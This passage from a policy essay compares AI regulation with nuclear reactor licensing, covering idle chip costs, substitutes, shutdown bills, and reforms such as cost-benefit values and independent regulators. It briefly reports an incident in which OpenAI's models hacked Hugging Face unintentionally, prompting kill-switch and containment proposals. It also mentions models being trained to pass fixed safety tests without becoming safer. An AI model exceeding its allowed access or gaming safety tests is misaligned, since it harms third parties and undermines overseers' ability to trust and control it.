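If investors also expect a 10 percent annual return, the first month costs another $83 million, for a total of $250 million. That is 2.5 percent of the purchase price, three times the monthly share for the idle reactor in the earlier example. The reactor would still have decades of service left, while chips face competition as soon as the manufacturer sells better ones.

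The monthly loss depends on how long the chips stay useful. Writing them off over three years would raise it to $278 million, and writing them off over six years would lower it to $139 million. An even write-off is also only an accounting rule, and the old chips keep more of their value if newer ones arrive late.

The example applies to a company whose chips have arrived but whose building cannot open, perhaps because it has no electricity. Most of the 75 projects that opponents disrupted do not fit this description, because a developer without permission to build has little reason to take delivery of chips. Multiplying $130 billion by 1.7 percent a month would therefore greatly exaggerate the loss. A company can also send spare chips to another site, which a utility could not do with a partly built reactor.

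While a regulator reviewed a model, the company could use its chips to run older models or train the next one, so the loss would come from missed sales. If the company expected to sell the model for a year before replacing it, a three-month review would take up a quarter of that time. The same review would take up about 0.6 percent of a reactor's 40-year life. A review that seems quick by nuclear standards could therefore be costly for an AI company, especially if its competitors did not face one.

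### Customers, substitutes and skills

AI companies mostly lack the protection that let American utilities pass a reactor's cost on to their customers. No state commission sets AI companies' prices to cover their costs, and customers can cancel. Four technology companies were expected to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Teirstein and Yoder. If the spending proves wasteful, their investors will bear most of the loss.

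Utilities that build power lines and other equipment for data centres work under something closer to the old cost-plus arrangement. One resident quoted by Fortune complained that the utility's customers, rather than the developer, pay for these improvements. If regulators let the utility earn a return on the equipment, it has the same reason to build expensively that it once had with reactors. This would raise household electricity bills, and the resulting public anger would make data centres harder to approve.

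Reactors also lost orders because coal and gas plants produced the same electricity. AI models are less interchangeable, and many customers will pay more for a better one, but cheaper models exist for simpler work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on computing for R1, a model it released in January 2025, though CSIS considers the full cost much higher. If a strict rule made the largest models expensive, some customers would switch to small ones that the rule did not cover.

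California's revenue threshold deliberately exempts small developers. This limits the burden on new companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as large ones. New York lawmakers tried to cover some cheaper models, then dropped the idea. The main substitute for AI is often human work, which is expensive, so a modest compliance cost is unlikely to price AI as a whole out of the market.

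The clearest difference from nuclear power is that AI has not lost its skilled workforce. Vogtle's builders had to train a workforce after thirty years without new reactors. AI companies are hiring and building at record speed, and no long halt has broken up their teams. A long pause might cause a loss of skills, probably most of all in the specialised trades that build chip factories and data centres. That loss would be a result of the pause, so it cannot explain any present cost.

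### When one company's accident affects the others

The accident at Three Mile Island changed the rules for every reactor owner, and AI has begun to show the same pattern. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, they cited a recent case in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone intending it. A month later, because of the same incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

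Both proposals would apply to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. They also revive the idea of shutdown rules, which legislators seemed to have abandoned. Within weeks of the accident, members of Congress were proposing to let a federal department order shutdowns. CSIS's comparison, which ends in June, had found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

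Mythos had a similar effect without any accident, since its abilities alone led an administration opposed to regulation to consider reviewing models before release. Each developer therefore has an interest in how carefully the others work. Reactor owners responded to the same problem by setting up INPO to inspect one another's plants.

### Differences between a model and a reactor

A developer can change a model after release, or add filters that block dangerous requests, without tearing anything out. Late rules therefore cost less to meet than they did for reactors, which weakens the case for settling every question in advance. It also means an approval can go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model. The advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because it cannot recall other people's copies.

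AI models also cross borders much more easily than reactors do. A country can decide for itself how safe its reactors must be, and inspectors can visit them. A strict AI rule may have little effect if people can use a model from elsewhere, which supports the complaint that such rules mainly burden domestic companies. For the same reason, a country with lax rules can expose everyone else to its mistakes, and national rules alone can't solve either problem.

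In the early 1970s even an unopposed reactor application took two years, and an AI company would probably have replaced its model before a review that long ended. For this reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that required transparency is a better starting point than detailed rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53 because the law leaves room to experiment. ARI instead wants an agency that can set standards itself, because California's legislature has to amend SB 53 whenever its definitions go out of date.

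*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report supports SB 53 largely because it makes companies produce evidence for later decisions. The AEC needed more from its early reactor rules, because it had to use them to decide whether each plant was safe enough to build.

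The worst outcome may also be larger and harder to estimate for AI than for a reactor. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains, which limits what an accident can release. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but these are thresholds for which risks the law covers, not upper limits on the harm. Singer and colleagues want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make AI's abilities grow extremely fast.

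This weakens the analogy with ALARA in particular. Critics of that rule object to spending heavily on reducing doses too small to have a measurable effect. A developer who spends too little on preventing a mass attack could cause much greater harm than a plant manager who spends too little on reducing such doses. But people can use a large, uncertain danger to justify almost any demand, so such a danger makes a clear stopping point both more necessary and harder to choose.

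### What better-designed rules would cost

Several ideas from nuclear reform could make AI rules more predictable. Each would give up some safety or some public influence.

#### Explicit values for costs and benefits

A regulator could publish how much a company must spend to reduce a risk, as the NRC did for radiation. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people. At about $9 million per death prevented, the figure behind the NRC's current value, the attack would do $90 billion of harm. The safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 1,800.

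A company would then know when it could stop, but only if someone could estimate that probability, and two competent experts might differ by a factor of a hundred. Safety could suffer because regulators could neglect dangers they cannot measure, and a company could defeat a sensible requirement by disputing the numbers. Discrimination and loss of privacy are even harder to quantify. Fraser and Bello y Villarino still favour weighing costs and benefits, because companies do it anyway and should do it openly. They want regulators and the people affected to help decide what is acceptable, which would protect public influence but slow decisions.

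#### A test for new demands on existing systems

Under a rule like the NRC's on backfits, officials could impose a new requirement on a released model only if the requirement improved safety substantially and the improvement justified the cost. This would protect companies from frequent minor changes. But the rule would be dangerous if it delayed action on a newly discovered ability, such as helping people attack hospitals' computers, so it would need an exception for urgent threats, like the NRC's exception for changes needed to ensure adequate protection.

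The test is also less necessary than it was for reactors, because software is usually cheap to change and the American laws do not require models to be approved. It would be most useful if Congress created licences. It would also be better than the EU's exemption for unchanged products, which spares existing systems from new duties whether or not they are worthwhile.

#### Early decisions that bind the regulator

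An AI company might want approval before it spends billions on training, much as utilities wanted approval before building a plant. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until the company has trained it, so a binding approval given before training could force the regulator to accept a dangerous product.

A safer version would fix the tests before the results are known. The regulator might name the dangerous abilities it will look for and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. Vogtle's licence similarly set required results that inspectors could check at the end of construction. Fixed tests can still miss an ability nobody expected, and developers might train models to do well on the tests without making them safer.

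Early decisions suit data centres better because a developer can state the building's size, water use and electricity demand before construction. An early decision would give the developer certainty but remove residents' chance to object later, so residents would need reliable figures at the start.

#### Time-limited hearings

A deadline would have no effect on frontier models in California or New York, which hold no hearings on them. For data centres, it could reduce the risk that a finished building stands empty. As with reactors, the timing of the hearing matters more than its length. Six months of argument before the company orders its chips might cost a few million dollars in planning and land, while the same delay with $10 billion of chips idle would cost about $1 billion.

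A short deadline would burden volunteers most, since they have to find experts and read technical documents in their spare time. A hearing that excludes them may also fail to end the dispute. Monterey Park's voters used a ballot measure, and state legislators can impose a moratorium whatever the local deadline. Public money for independent experts would help residents meet a deadline, though developers might object to paying for their opponents' evidence.

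#### An independent regulator

A specialised federal agency could update technical rules faster than a legislature, and companies would not have to follow a different law in each state. The agency could also check companies' claims. During Europe's negotiations, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to letting companies "grade their own homework". Illinois's compulsory audits are one way to address that objection.

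The public would lose some influence if a national agency replaced state laws. California, New York and Illinois have tried slightly different rules, and one state's mistake does not bind the others. An error by a federal regulator would affect every developer, as the AEC's changing requirements affected every reactor. An agency that could block a model would need firmer limits on its discretion than one that only collects reports, because each month of review could use up much of the model's useful life.

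A regulator would find it hard to stay independent in a field with so few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53. Strict limits on moving between companies and government would reduce conflicts of interest, but they could also leave the regulator without people who understand the models.
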